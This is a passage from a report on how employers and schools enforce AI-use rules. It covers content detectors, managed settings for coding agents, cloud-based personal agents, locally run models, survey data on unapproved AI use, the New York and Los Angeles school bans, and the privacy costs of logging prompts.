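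Placeholders do less harm when a model is sorting documents into categories, which rarely depends on someone's name, than when it is writing a letter to that person. Saha and colleagues had models predict from case documents whether a state had violated human rights. Masking names, dates and places lowered F1 by at most 0.03, and didn't lower it for one model that saw labelled placeholders.

*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that randomly changes characters throughout the prompt instead of detecting sensitive words. The provider's model then repairs what it can. It can usually restore a common word from the context, but it is less likely to recover a rare surname. This protects sensitive words that a detector would miss, but it would also scramble the clerk's figures, which the model would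 have little chance of repairing.

### Why rules about purpose are harder

A rule about purpose, such as "do not use AI to assess job applicants", depends on what someone will do with the answer, which the prompt may not reveal. A recruiter who pastes in a CV and asks for a summary may be deciding whom to interview or introducing a new colleague to the team, and no detector could determine which from the text alone.

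Errors are hard to measure when a rule depends on what the user does with the AI's answer. Researchers can mark every Social Security number in a set of prompts and count how many the software finds. But to mark the prompts used to assess job applicants, they would have to know what each user did next. Without that information, an employer can't calculate the software's recall or false-positive rate, and may take few alarms as a sign that staff are following the rule.

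Ready-made safety classifiers, which label prompts as safe or unsafe, are poorly suited to enforcing a company's own policy because they are built to detect the purposes their developers had in mind. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested such classifiers on 669,280 requests for misinformation. Two older versions of Meta's Llama Guard typically flagged under 10%, and many of the requests didn't fit the classifiers' categories of harm. A breach of a company's hiring policy is even less likely to fit those categories. A language model given the policy could catch an explicit request to rank candidates, but it might also flag a manager drafting a job advert or an employee polishing their own CV.

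PayPal's gateway mostly doesn't need to infer what a prompt is for, because the company sets the data protection policy for each use case in advance and each business application identifies itself when it calls a model. An employer could use the same arrangement to block its recruitment software from calling a model. This works for software with one known purpose, but an ordinary chatbot accepts any request, and its users don't declare a purpose before typing.

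The employer could instead replace the rule about purpose with a ban on putting applicants' files into AI tools. Software can check for violations of this ban much more reliably, but the ban would also stop a recruiter from having a CV translated, which the original rule allows.

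## AI agents, desktop apps and models that run locally

The detectors in browsers and proxies examine text that a person types, pastes or uploads. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running programs, browsing or sending email, can fetch text on its own. If the payroll clerk told an agent to check last month's overtime, the agent could open the records without the clerk pasting anything. Whether the employer could stop it depends largely on where the agent runs.

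### Agents installed on the laptop

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming agents that can run on the user's laptop, where they read and edit files and run commands. The models they use run on the providers' servers. A proxy that decrypts traffic may capture what the agent sends to the model, but it can't detect the agent deleting a file, because that happens entirely on the laptop.

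Employers can restrict an agent through managed settings, which override the user's own. For Claude Code, these settings control which tools, commands, servers and network destinations the agent can use, according to Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization*. They can come from Anthropic's administration console, device-management software or a file on the laptop. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a similar agent whose settings file sits in a system folder that only someone with administrator rights can write to, so users without those rights can't change it.

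Suppose the clerk's employer has programmers who use Claude Code to maintain its payroll software. The employer can require them to sign in with an account from its own organisation. Logins from any other organisation's account fail, according to brewpirate's *Authentication API*, an unofficial copy of the settings reference. An account restriction header applies a similar limit at the proxy, but it requires decrypting traffic, which this setting does not. The setting covers only Claude Code, so a programmer could still open a personal account in a browser.

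The employer can also decide which outside tools the agent may use. Agents often connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to databases, file stores and other software. An administrator can give Claude Code a list of permitted MCP servers and a list of forbidden ones. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, developers can add entries to the permitted list unless the administrator also turns on a lock. If the lock is on but nobody has supplied a permitted list, Claude Code accepts every server that isn't on the forbidden list.

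Limits on commands work similarly. OpenAI's sample policy for Codex requires the agent to ask before it opens a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The policy also lets Codex run either in a read-only mode or in one where it can change files in its working folder. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes an experimental setting that lists the network domains Codex's commands may and may not contact. Amp, another coding agent, can block commands that match a pattern, according to its *Enterprise Managed Settings*. Security vendors have begun to manage these rules too. Cato Networks' *Advanced Configuration for Claude Code* describes how an administrator can set the permitted models, commands and files across a company's staff laptops.

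A rule that makes the agent ask the user for approval helps guard against the agent's own mistakes, but it does little to stop a user who wants to break the policy, because that user can approve the action.

An employer can distribute Codex settings as requirements, which users can't override, or as managed defaults, which users can change while working (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Enterprise Admin Setup*). If a user's own setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Enterprise Deployment*).

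OpenAI's compliance interface, which gives employers a copy of business conversations, doesn't cover Codex when it runs on a laptop, according to PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*. Employers can have Codex send activity data to their own systems instead, but PromptArmor notes that this setting is a default that users can change. So an employer can forbid a command more reliably than it can find out which commands the agent ran.

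Anthropic's equivalent interface also misses some of what Claude Code does on the laptop, including some file access and the contents of commands. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* recommends combining the interface with Claude Code's own activity data and with device and network logs.

### Where the laptop's policy stops

Anthropic is unusually open about the limits of its managed settings. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can edit the policy, so device-management software can reinstall it on a schedule. The settings also apply only to Claude Code, not to other programs that call the same model, so the employer needs some control over which other programs run.

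An administrator can also switch off most of a policy by accident. If a laptop receives settings from both Anthropic's console and the employer's device-management software, Claude Code by default uses the console's settings and ignores most of the device-management ones, even if the console sets only one minor option. It gives no warning, although a status command shows which source it skipped. It still enforces a few restrictions from the skipped source, including, in recent versions, the list of forbidden MCP servers. Administrators can set Claude Code to merge the two sources instead.

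If the policy file contains garbled text, Claude Code refuses to start, which stops work but prevents anyone from using it without the policy. If the file is missing, or the operating system won't let Claude Code read it, Claude Code starts without that policy and work continues. An employer that relies on the file would therefore have to check individual laptops to be sure it is in force.

Which managed settings Claude Code can read depends mostly on where the session runs. Cowork, an agent in the Claude desktop app that works with the user's files, is built on Claude Code but doesn't read the same policies. The table shows which managed settings Claude Code can read in each kind of session, excluding cloud environments that the employer hosts.

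| | Policy stored on the laptop | Policy from Anthropic's console |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code on the laptop** | Yes | Yes |
| **Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud** | No | Yes |
| **Cowork on the laptop** | Yes | No |
| **Cowork on the laptop, inside a full virtual machine** | No | No |
| **Cowork in Anthropic's cloud** | No | No |

Rules that an employer writes in the console for its programmers don't apply when a payroll clerk uses Cowork. Cowork runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps it away from the rest of the laptop. This is a strong protection in itself, but the employer's detailed rules don't apply inside it. Other controls still apply to Cowork, such as Anthropic's check on where users may get add-ons.

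Codex also has a local version and a cloud version. On a laptop, the operating system enforces a sandbox that limits which files and sites the agent can reach. The cloud version runs in isolated containers that OpenAI manages and has no access to the user's machine. Once it has installed the software it needs, the cloud agent works offline unless someone turns on internet access for that environment.

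### Agents on the provider's servers

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 for some of its more expensive plans and extended them on 2 December to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

Each Dot has a dedicated cloud computer, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. A Dot can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that a Dot can also work directly on its owner's laptop, but only with permission, and that Meta's rival agent, Muse, also runs on a dedicated cloud computer. SpaceXSI's Grok Bot has the same design. It keeps working when the user closes the laptop and runs commands on the user's machine only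 if allowed.

Where some products run depends on how the person opens them. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, runs in the cloud when someone uses it on the web or a phone, but the desktop app can also use local files and programs with permission. This is OpenAI's description from July 2026, which Willison (2026) quoted as an unsuccessful attempt to clarify the product. Employers may also struggle to tell staff which version their laptop rules cover.

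Suppose the payroll clerk connects the company's online file storage to a Dot in a personal ChatGPT account. From the company laptop, the clerk writes, "Check last month's overtime." The browser and the proxy can inspect that message, but it contains no Social Security number or salary. The Dot then requests the payroll records from the storage service, and they travel from the service's data centre to OpenAI's without passing through the laptop or the company network. The Dot can also email a correction to a colleague from the cloud.

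Some details might appear in the answer the clerk reads on the laptop. By then OpenAI already has the records.

A Dot can also read data without being asked. When it has no task, it looks for ways to help, with read-only connections to the owner's apps. As Riley explains, it can't send messages or change anything during that time. But reading a payroll file still sends its contents to OpenAI's servers, and there is no prompt for an employer's filter to check.

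OpenAI requires actions that could affect a user's accounts or share information to pass an automatic review, and its monitoring system can pause or stop a Dot. Subscribers in the United States approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). These safeguards are meant to catch danger and confirm the owner's consent. They can't apply the employer's rule about personal accounts, and the clerk would presumably consent.

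### Control at the connected services

An employer with a business workspace can set some limits inside ChatGPT. It may need to do so soon, because Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Administrators choose which outside apps ChatGPT can connect to, and for which users or roles, according to OpenAI Academy's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026). For most apps, the user must also connect an account.

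OpenAI also lets workspaces exclude Outlook emails and SharePoint files that carry selected Microsoft sensitivity labels, and restrict which Google Drive shared drives ChatGPT can use. The label check then happens at the connection between two cloud services instead of on the laptop, and it still misses unlabelled files.

None of these workspace settings applies to the Dot in the clerk's personal account. The employer has to block that one at the service that holds the records. Many business services let administrators decide which outside apps staff may authorise. If the employer doesn't authorise ChatGPT there, the clerk can't connect the Dot to the payroll folder on any device. The service can also log which files an app requests, but not the purpose of the request.

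Control may be split between the AI provider and the company whose app it connects to. In the task manager Todoist, for example, a user can revoke ChatGPT's access, but the prompt asking for approval before each change comes from ChatGPT, and Todoist can't alter it. An employer that wanted to limit the connection and require approvals would have to check the settings in both products.

Refusing to authorise an app doesn't block every way an AI agent can get into a work account. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT Work's cloud browser the ability to sign in to websites. The user types a username and password into a form, and the signed-in session then stays on a computer at OpenAI, according to Notebookcheck. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that work can continue after the user turns their own machine off. Because the login uses valid details, a list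 of authorised apps may not stop it. A service that admits only managed devices should refuse the login, because OpenAI's computer isn't one of them. For this kind of agent, controlling laptops helps an employer mainly by letting its other systems require a managed device for entry.

When an agent shares a clerk's credentials, the service may also be unable to tell the clerk's actions from the agent's. OpenAI has previewed agents that have their own identity and credentials, which an employer sets up for one job, such as processing invoices. Microsoft is working with OpenAI so that employers can manage these agents through Agent 365, its system for governing agents. An employer could then allow the invoice agent to read only invoices, and check the logs to see what it did. Customers start with small pilots, so there is little experience of how well this works.

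OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, according to Keverenge. If the clerk emailed a payroll record to one of these addresses from a work account, the message would pass through the company's mail system, where ordinary DLP could inspect it.

### Models on the user's own machine

When an open-weight model runs on a laptop, there is no provider, connected service or outgoing traffic through which the employer can enforce its policy. If the policy forbids using AI to choose whom to dismiss, for example, the employer has to detect or block the model on the laptop itself.

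Software allowlists are the most direct way to do this. The operating system runs only programs that the administrator has approved. Windows, for example, can identify approved programs by publisher, location on disk or file hash. The rules cover the program that runs the model but not the weights, which are a data file. Someone can therefore copy the weights to the laptop, but can't use them without an approved program that loads them.

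This suits a payroll clerk, who needs a short and stable list of programs. It suits programmers less well because they often need general tools such as the Python language, which can also run models. Blocking Python would stop much of their work.

A program inventory is less intrusive. Management software lists the programs on each laptop, usually by name, version and publisher, and an administrator can search the list for well-known programs that run models. The list doesn't show how anyone has used a program. It may also miss a program that runs without installation, or a model included in an application with another main purpose. Searching the disk for common file formats for model weights, or for unusually large files, can help.

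Hardware sets another limit. The memory a model's weights occupy, in bytes, is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Using fewer bits saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| **4 billion** | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| **30 billion** | 60 GB | 15 GB |
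| **70 billion** | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| **1 trillion** | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

The laptop also needs memory for the conversation and for its other programs, so an office machine with 16 GB can hold a model with 4 billion parameters but not one with 70 billion. Ordinary laptops therefore can't hold the largest models, even if the employer has no policy against them, but a small model may be good enough to summarise a memo or rank a list of employees. This limit will probably matter less as small models improve. It also doesn't apply if the clerk connects to a larger computer elsewhere, although that creates network traffic that the employer can block or inspect.

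None of these methods reads the prompt. Some DLP products can stop listed programs from opening protected files, which would keep the payroll file out of a model runner the employer already knows about.

### Restricting an agent or model that the user installs

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, combines several of these difficulties. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, acknowledges that it is very useful but treats it as a problem of privileged access. Security teams use that term for accounts with unusually wide rights. The comparison fits because an agent that acts with the clerk's permissions can open whatever the clerk can open.

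An employer could ban OpenClaw in its written policy, but Anthropic's or OpenAI's managed settings wouldn't enforce the ban, since they apply to those companies' own agents. A software allowlist on the work laptop could enforce it. If OpenClaw used a hosted model, the company proxy might also help, for instance by adding Anthropic's account restriction header to block a personal API key. If it used a local model, it would send no request for the provider to refuse. If an employee ran the agent on a home computer and gave it a work login, the employer would depend on the work service to refuse the agent access.

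Governments have ordered the removal of AI products from their own machines. In October 2026, a US Homeland Security order barred civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek products because sensitive data could reach Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*). That reason applies to DeepSeek's own chatbot, whose domain an agency can block on its network. It applies much less to a downloaded DeepSeek model running offline, which sends the company no data. An agency would have to search its own computers to find such a copy.

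## How often each control is bypassed

An employer can't calculate a bypass rate from its own logs, because a control usually doesn't record what it missed. Most published figures instead measure how many people use AI tools or accounts that their employer hasn't approved, which is easier to count. Often, the employer had no control for them to bypass. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 35% of the security managers surveyed had a written rule about what staff must not enter into prompts but no technical means of enforcing it. At one of those companies, a payroll clerk could paste a record into a personal AI account and no technical control would block it.

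### How common unapproved use is

Some figures come from security products that record what customers' employees do on company computers and networks. Netskope, which sells network security, publishes such data every year. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) uses data from the company's own DLP software, and Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a security company that Akamai recently bought.

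The rest come from surveys. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) describes one that Wakefield Research ran for PagerDuty, which sells IT operations software. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* summarises another, by the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe, which sells software meant to improve staff security habits. MarketingProfs covers a survey by the news site Cybernews, and HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers one by the computer maker Lenovo. Mitchell's figures come from a survey commissioned by BlackFog, which sells data security software.

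| Funder | Sample and method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Netskope** | Customers' usage data, October 2024 to October 2025 | 47% of AI users used personal accounts, down from 78% |
| **Cyberhaven** | Usage data from 222 companies, 2025 | Personal accounts made up 32.3% of ChatGPT use and 58.2% of Claude use |
| **Akamai** | LayerX's usage data, published August 2026 | 47% of AI conversations took place under personal identities, and over 60% of those with ChatGPT |
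| **PagerDuty, via Janke** | Survey of 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million in four countries, April 2026 | 66% had used AI at work while believing company policy forbade it |
| **National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe, via ASIS International** | Survey of 6,500 people in seven countries | 43% shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge |
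| **Cybernews, via MarketingProfs** | Survey of 1,003 employed US adults, August 2025 | 59% used AI tools their employer hadn't approved |
| **Lenovo, via HRD** | Survey of 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | Up to a third used AI without oversight from IT |
| **BlackFog, via Mitchell** | Survey of 400 security decision-makers at UK and US companies with over 500 staff, November 2026 | 47% had seen sensitive data exposed through AI, and 77% of those said an approved tool was involved |

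### Why the figures disagree

Netskope counts people, while Akamai counts conversations. Netskope's 47% includes people who use a personal account alongside a company one, according to ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year*. If a clerk held 19 conversations in a business account and one in a personal account, Netskope would count the clerk as a personal-account user, but Akamai would count only 5% of the clerk's conversations as personal.

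That can't explain why Cyberhaven puts personal use of ChatGPT at 32.3% and Akamai puts it at over 60%, since both measure activity. The two companies have different customers, and their data may cover different periods. Employers that bought Cyberhaven's DLP software may also have had stricter account rules to begin with.

Cyberhaven finds 54 AI apps in use at the median organisation, while Netskope finds an average of eight. A difference that large probably reflects what each vendor counts as an AI app, or as use of one, more than how their customers behave.

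The definition of "sensitive" varies just as much. Cyberhaven reports that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools involve sensitive data, as defined by each customer's own rules. The payroll record would count even if the clerk pasted it into the approved account. Netskope instead counts policy breaches, and finds that about 3% of AI users at the average organisation commit one in a given month. It notes that this figure covers only detected breaches, and that half of organisations have no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps.

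The Wakefield survey asked about use people believed was forbidden, while Cybernews asked about tools the employer hadn't approved, which may include tools nobody has ruled on. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools. Janke describes the 66% once as a share of all the office staff surveyed and once as a share of those who had used AI.

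The sponsors tend to recommend the kind of product they sell. An executive at Okta, which sells sign-on systems, said that 52% of workers use unapproved AI tools and advised companies to prioritise "identity-centric controls", according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. PagerDuty recommends platforms with governance and automation, and BlackFog recommends technical controls that stop disclosures as they happen. The numbers may still be accurate, but a security company has more reason to publish how much risky use its product found than how much it missed, which is what an employer needs to know to judge the product.

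### Five conditions that can fail

Usage data from company laptops and networks can't show how often staff switch to a personal device, such as a phone. In the Wakefield survey, 89% of people who use AI for their job had first used it outside work. Most therefore had some way to reach AI without their employer's equipment, though the figure doesn't show how many use that access for work tasks.

Use of another account is the best-measured failure. Akamai describes people signing up for personal subscriptions with their work email addresses, which a check on email addresses would miss. It attributes 14.4% of conversations to these accounts, but is inconsistent about whether that is a share of all conversations or only of those under work addresses. An account restriction header could catch these cases because it doesn't rely on the email address.

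Staff may also use an application that the control doesn't cover. An employer that inspects prompts only in the browser can miss programming agents. *Beyond Shadow AI* (Canzanese, 2026) reports that the share of organisations using one such agent, Claude Code, rose from a negligible level to 75% in a year, and the share using Codex rose to 58%. According to IT Brief, these figures cover a subset of Netskope's customers. They also don't show how many staff in each organisation use the tools. Use of agents for other office work is growing too. Cyberhaven's *The 2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), a mid-year update, found 43.2% more users of these apps on laptops and other endpoints. In the BlackFog survey, 56% of security managers said that agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls.

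Some sensitive content gets through because the software doesn't recognise it. Detectors handle fixed formats far better than names or descriptions, and Akamai argues that chatbots make the problem worse because staff reveal information in fragments over many messages, each of which looks harmless. This is plausible, but Akamai doesn't measure how often it happens. BlackFog's finding about approved tools also suggests that recognising content matters, since a rule about which tools to use can't stop someone from putting the wrong data into a permitted one. As Mitchell reports it, however, the finding doesn't distinguish business accounts from personal ones, so the payroll clerk's paste might count as an incident with an approved tool, although the real failure was the choice of account.

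Finally, the control may not have a particular AI service or model on its list. Netskope tracks more than 1,600 AI apps, while Edge inspects prompts on 21. A short list still covers most use. In Akamai's data, more than 20% of an average organisation's staff use each of the top four apps, fewer than 5% use any app beyond the tenth, and almost nobody uses the thirtieth. But the apps missing from the list may be the ones whose data handling the employer knows least about.

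Use of locally run models is even harder to measure. Cyberhaven found that Chinese models made up half of the open-weight model use it saw on endpoints, but this doesn't show what share of staff run open-weight models.

### Accident, convenience and determined evasion

The clerk might paste the record into the wrong account because the browser was still signed in to it. Other workers break a rule because they don't know it. Fortune (2026) reports that 34% of workers don't know which AI tools their employer has approved, and only 21% say anyone has ever warned them about AI policy. In the National Cybersecurity Alliance survey, 58% of AI users had received no training on AI's security or privacy risks. A warning in the browser, or a header that allows only the approved account, should prevent many of these mistakes.

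Some people know the rule but find the forbidden tool quicker or better. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes a report from MIT's Project NANDA that attributes this preference to how easily staff can use consumer chatbots and adapt them to their work. *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (TechIntelPro, 2026) reports that 60% of employees in a January 2026 BlackFog survey said they would accept security risks from unapproved tools to work faster or meet deadlines. Blocking a tool makes it less convenient, which will be enough to stop many people, but others may switch to their phones, where the employer can't see what they do.

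The Wakefield survey's 66% is the share of people who went against what they believed the policy to be. It doesn't show that they got past any technical control, or that determined evasion is widespread. In the same survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than ask and risk a refusal. Of those who had used AI outside company policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning or disciplinary action.

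Cyberhaven says people use personal accounts out of convenience, negligence or a wish to get past restrictions, but doesn't estimate how common each reason is. The clearest cases of determined evasion are the fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported and the heavy use of ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI barred it, both outside the office. Office controls seem best suited to accidents and mild temptation, which may cause most unapproved use, though nobody has measured the proportions.

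### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City banned it up to eighth grade and allowed high schools a limited set of approved tools. Los Angeles banned its use on district devices for one year for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York had blocked it on school devices and networks a month later. By August 2023 New York had welcomed the technology and Los Angeles was considering looser rules (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

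On the Los Angeles school district's Chromebooks, filtering software called Lightspeed now blocks any site or app it categorises as an AI tool, and a comparable program covers tablets. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the block also applies on a student's own device if the student signs in to a district profile. Otherwise, the district has no mechanism or policy to stop students from using AI on their own devices for schoolwork.

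The software can record app use on district devices to the second, so the district should be able to tell whether students have stopped opening chatbots on them, but not whether students are using chatbots for homework on their phones instead. In Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025), many educators said they had no way to stop children from using ChatGPT on personal devices. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes an Ohio principal who has Gemini switched off at school but says nearly all of his students can reach it on their smartphones.

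AI built into permitted software is a problem even on the school's own laptops. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) lists design tools such as Canva, translation apps for English learners and programs that read text aloud. Blocking all of these would remove help that some students need. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that turning off generative AI for a whole school may be impossible. He said districts that announce a ban probably mean chatbots and tools that do students' assignments for them.

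Search is the hardest case, because Google puts AI-generated summaries above its ordinary results and offers a conversational AI Mode. In tests that Education Week (2026) covered in July, researchers posing as children found that AI Mode answered every homework question they asked, and nobody could disable it. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* reports that parents could block Google's site or app, but this restricted search as a whole, and Google documented no setting that removed only the AI answers.

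Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summaries, but students still see them. Schools elsewhere have gone further. The president of the American Association of School Librarians told K-12 Dive that many colleagues had stopped students from conversing with the summary tool on school devices. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Google said in November that it planned to give schools an on/off switch for AI. A school can block a separate chatbot by itself, but it largely depends on the provider to remove AI from a search engine that students still need to use.

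The provider's default settings also determine how much a school has to do. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school students. In August 2026, Google opened the Gemini tab in its Classroom software to students of all ages, except in districts that had already turned Gemini off. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers runs on personal accounts, so a district can block the site on its devices but can't set rules for it through a school workspace.

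Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try to ban AI because it is in everything. Clancy also thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Google's planned switch may be an example, although it appeared after months of criticism from several sources. In class, a filter on the laptop and a teacher who can see the phones may be enough to keep chatbots out of schoolwork, but neither helps much with homework.

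### Offering approved tools or blocking the rest

Many people in the industry argue that employers reduce unapproved AI use more by giving staff a good approved tool than by blocking the others. This is reasonable because an approved account removes much of the reason to use a personal one. In BlackFog's January survey of 2,000 UK and US employees (IT Brief, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026), 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. The question was hypothetical, so the result doesn't show that these employees would stop using unapproved tools once they had an approved one.

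The MIT report found staff using personal AI tools for work at over 90% of companies, while only 40% had bought an official subscription. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. The gap suggests that staff want more AI tools than their companies provide, although if both figures describe the same companies, staff at most companies with a subscription were also using personal tools.

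Netskope has the best data in favour of offering tools. Over a year, the share of AI users with a personal account fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with a company-managed account rose from 25% to 62%. However, the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. For every 100 users at the start, 78 used personal accounts; a year later, about 141 out of 300 did. This implies that the number of people using personal accounts rose by about 80%, though the calculation is rough because it combines averages across different organisations.

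Company accounts may therefore have attracted new users more than they moved existing users off personal accounts. The share of people using both rose from 4% to 9%, which Netskope takes as a sign that company tools still lack convenience or features that people want. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* draws a similar conclusion from the Cybernews survey, so an employer that offers a weak tool may gain little.

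Netskope also concludes that blocking has been very effective. In its data, 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps, and the average organisation actively blocks ten. The number of AI apps Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the average organisation went from using six to using eight. But most people use only a few popular apps, so the average might have stayed low without any blocking. The 1% of organisations with the most apps, where Netskope says controls are laxer, went from using 47 to using 89. That increase supports Netskope's argument better, but those organisations may just be keener on AI.

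Many employers introduced company accounts and blocked other apps during the same period, so Netskope's data can't separate the two effects. None of these surveys and usage reports includes a controlled comparison. The closest evidence comes from the studies of country blocks by Bao and colleagues and by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which had comparison groups but didn't test an approved alternative. A large employer could run a better test by randomly assigning departments to receive an approved tool, a block, both or neither. It would also have to ask staff anonymously about AI use on their phones, because a department whose staff had just moved their prompts to private devices would otherwise look like a success.

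Until someone does this, it is plausible but unproven that offering an approved tool works better than blocking unapproved ones. Most employers can do both. The payroll clerk already had a business account, so in this case the employer also needed to control which accounts people used.

### What each control depends on

| Control | Condition it needs | Likely failure | Evidence on frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
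| **Written rule or warning** | Staff know the rule and accept it | They don't know it, or ignore it | 34% don't know which tools are approved (Fortune); 66% used AI they believed was forbidden (Janke) |
| **Blocking AI sites by name** | A managed device or network, and a complete list | A private phone, or AI inside a permitted site | Los Angeles schools can't cover most use on personal devices (Dale); no rate |
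| **Managed browser or extension** | Staff use that browser, on a site it covers | A desktop app or programming agent | Claude Code is in use at 75% of organisations (Canzanese); share of staff unknown |
| **Proxy that decrypts traffic** | Traffic passes through it, and the app accepts its certificate | An app with certificate pinning, or an agent in the provider's cloud | 56% of security managers say agents fall outside their controls (Mitchell) |
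| **Account restriction header** | Decrypted traffic and a provider that honours the header | Another provider, or a private device | 47% of conversations use personal identities (Akamai), but the share of employers using the header is unknown |
| **Content detection** | Data in a form the software recognises | Names, descriptions and fragments | Laboratory tests show many misses; no rate for ordinary office use |
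| **Managed settings for an agent** | Staff use that agent where it reads the settings | A different agent, or a cloud version | Anthropic documents the gaps; no rate |
| **Software allowlist** | The employer controls which programs run | An approved general tool that can run a model | Cyberhaven detects local models but gives no share of staff |
| **Provider's location and identity checks** | Accurate information about the user | Fraudulent or borrowed accounts | Bao and colleagues estimated more ChatGPT use in barred countries than elsewhere |

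## What monitoring costs workers, and what the law allows

A control on the user's device has to examine what staff type, and many controls also record it. An employer needs some record to investigate a leak or check how well its rules work. But the same record could show that a payroll clerk asked a chatbot about a sick child or a pay dispute. Privacy law limits what the employer may keep.

### What the employer records

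A filter that blocks sites by name may record only the laptop, the site and the time. A proxy that decrypts traffic can also record the full address of each page and the text of prompts and answers. DLP software can record the file a person tried to upload, the rule the upload broke and whether the person overrode a warning. These records usually include a username, because an administrator couldn't follow up on an alert without one.

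Microsoft says the audit log in its Purview service also captures prompts and responses, and how and when each person used an AI app. For Microsoft's own assistants, the log can list the files the AI opened to write its answer.

Purview lets an employer log the use of at least some AI products without logging what people said. For Security Copilot and Copilot in Fabric, Microsoft's data analysis service, it records that an interaction took place, but Microsoft says it doesn't capture the prompt or the answer unless an administrator adds a policy. An employer also needs such a policy to search the text of ChatGPT Enterprise conversations in Purview.

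Reading the text of AI conversations requires special permission. Viewing them in Microsoft Purview takes a "Content Viewer" role, according to AdminDroid, which makes reporting tools for Microsoft 365. Investigators can also search for conversations with Microsoft's tool for legal searches, then export the results or add them to a set for review. A line manager wouldn't normally have either kind of access, but could receive an exported copy.

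The employer decides how long to keep the text. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* explains that a retention policy sets when a conversation becomes eligible for deletion and whether the employer can preserve it for a lawsuit. It rates the effect on users as low because the policies "operate silently in the background". The policies don't disrupt staff's work, but staff also wouldn't notice if the employer extended the retention period from one month to seven years.

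On Microsoft's community site, a customer asked how capturing individual prompts could comply with European data protection law. The reply covered where Microsoft stores the prompts and how to delete them, but not whether an employer should collect them. The employer that switches the feature on has to decide that.

### Why prompts reveal more than browsing logs

A browsing log might show that a clerk spent six minutes on a chatbot's site at lunchtime, but the prompt might show that the clerk has depression, is behind on the rent and wants help writing a complaint about a supervisor. A search query can reveal some of this too, but people give a chatbot more background because it improves the answer. They also describe relatives and colleagues, who don't know that an employer is keeping the conversation.

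Records can reveal private facts even when they contain no content. In December 2025 the Czech Supreme Court confirmed that the state had to apologise to a person whose privacy it had violated through a law requiring the storage of traffic and location data on almost all telecoms users. The data allowed specific conclusions about users' private lives, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of rulings by national courts. Someone reading a log of prompts has less to infer, because users often state private facts outright.

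If an employer logs every prompt, it can see when a worker asks how to claim unpaid overtime or start a union. Staff may avoid such topics in a business account, which they know belongs to the company, and are more likely to discuss them in a personal account. But a clerk might also paste a payroll record into a personal account, and an employer that logs every prompt there to catch this would also collect the most private conversations.

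### How monitoring affects workers

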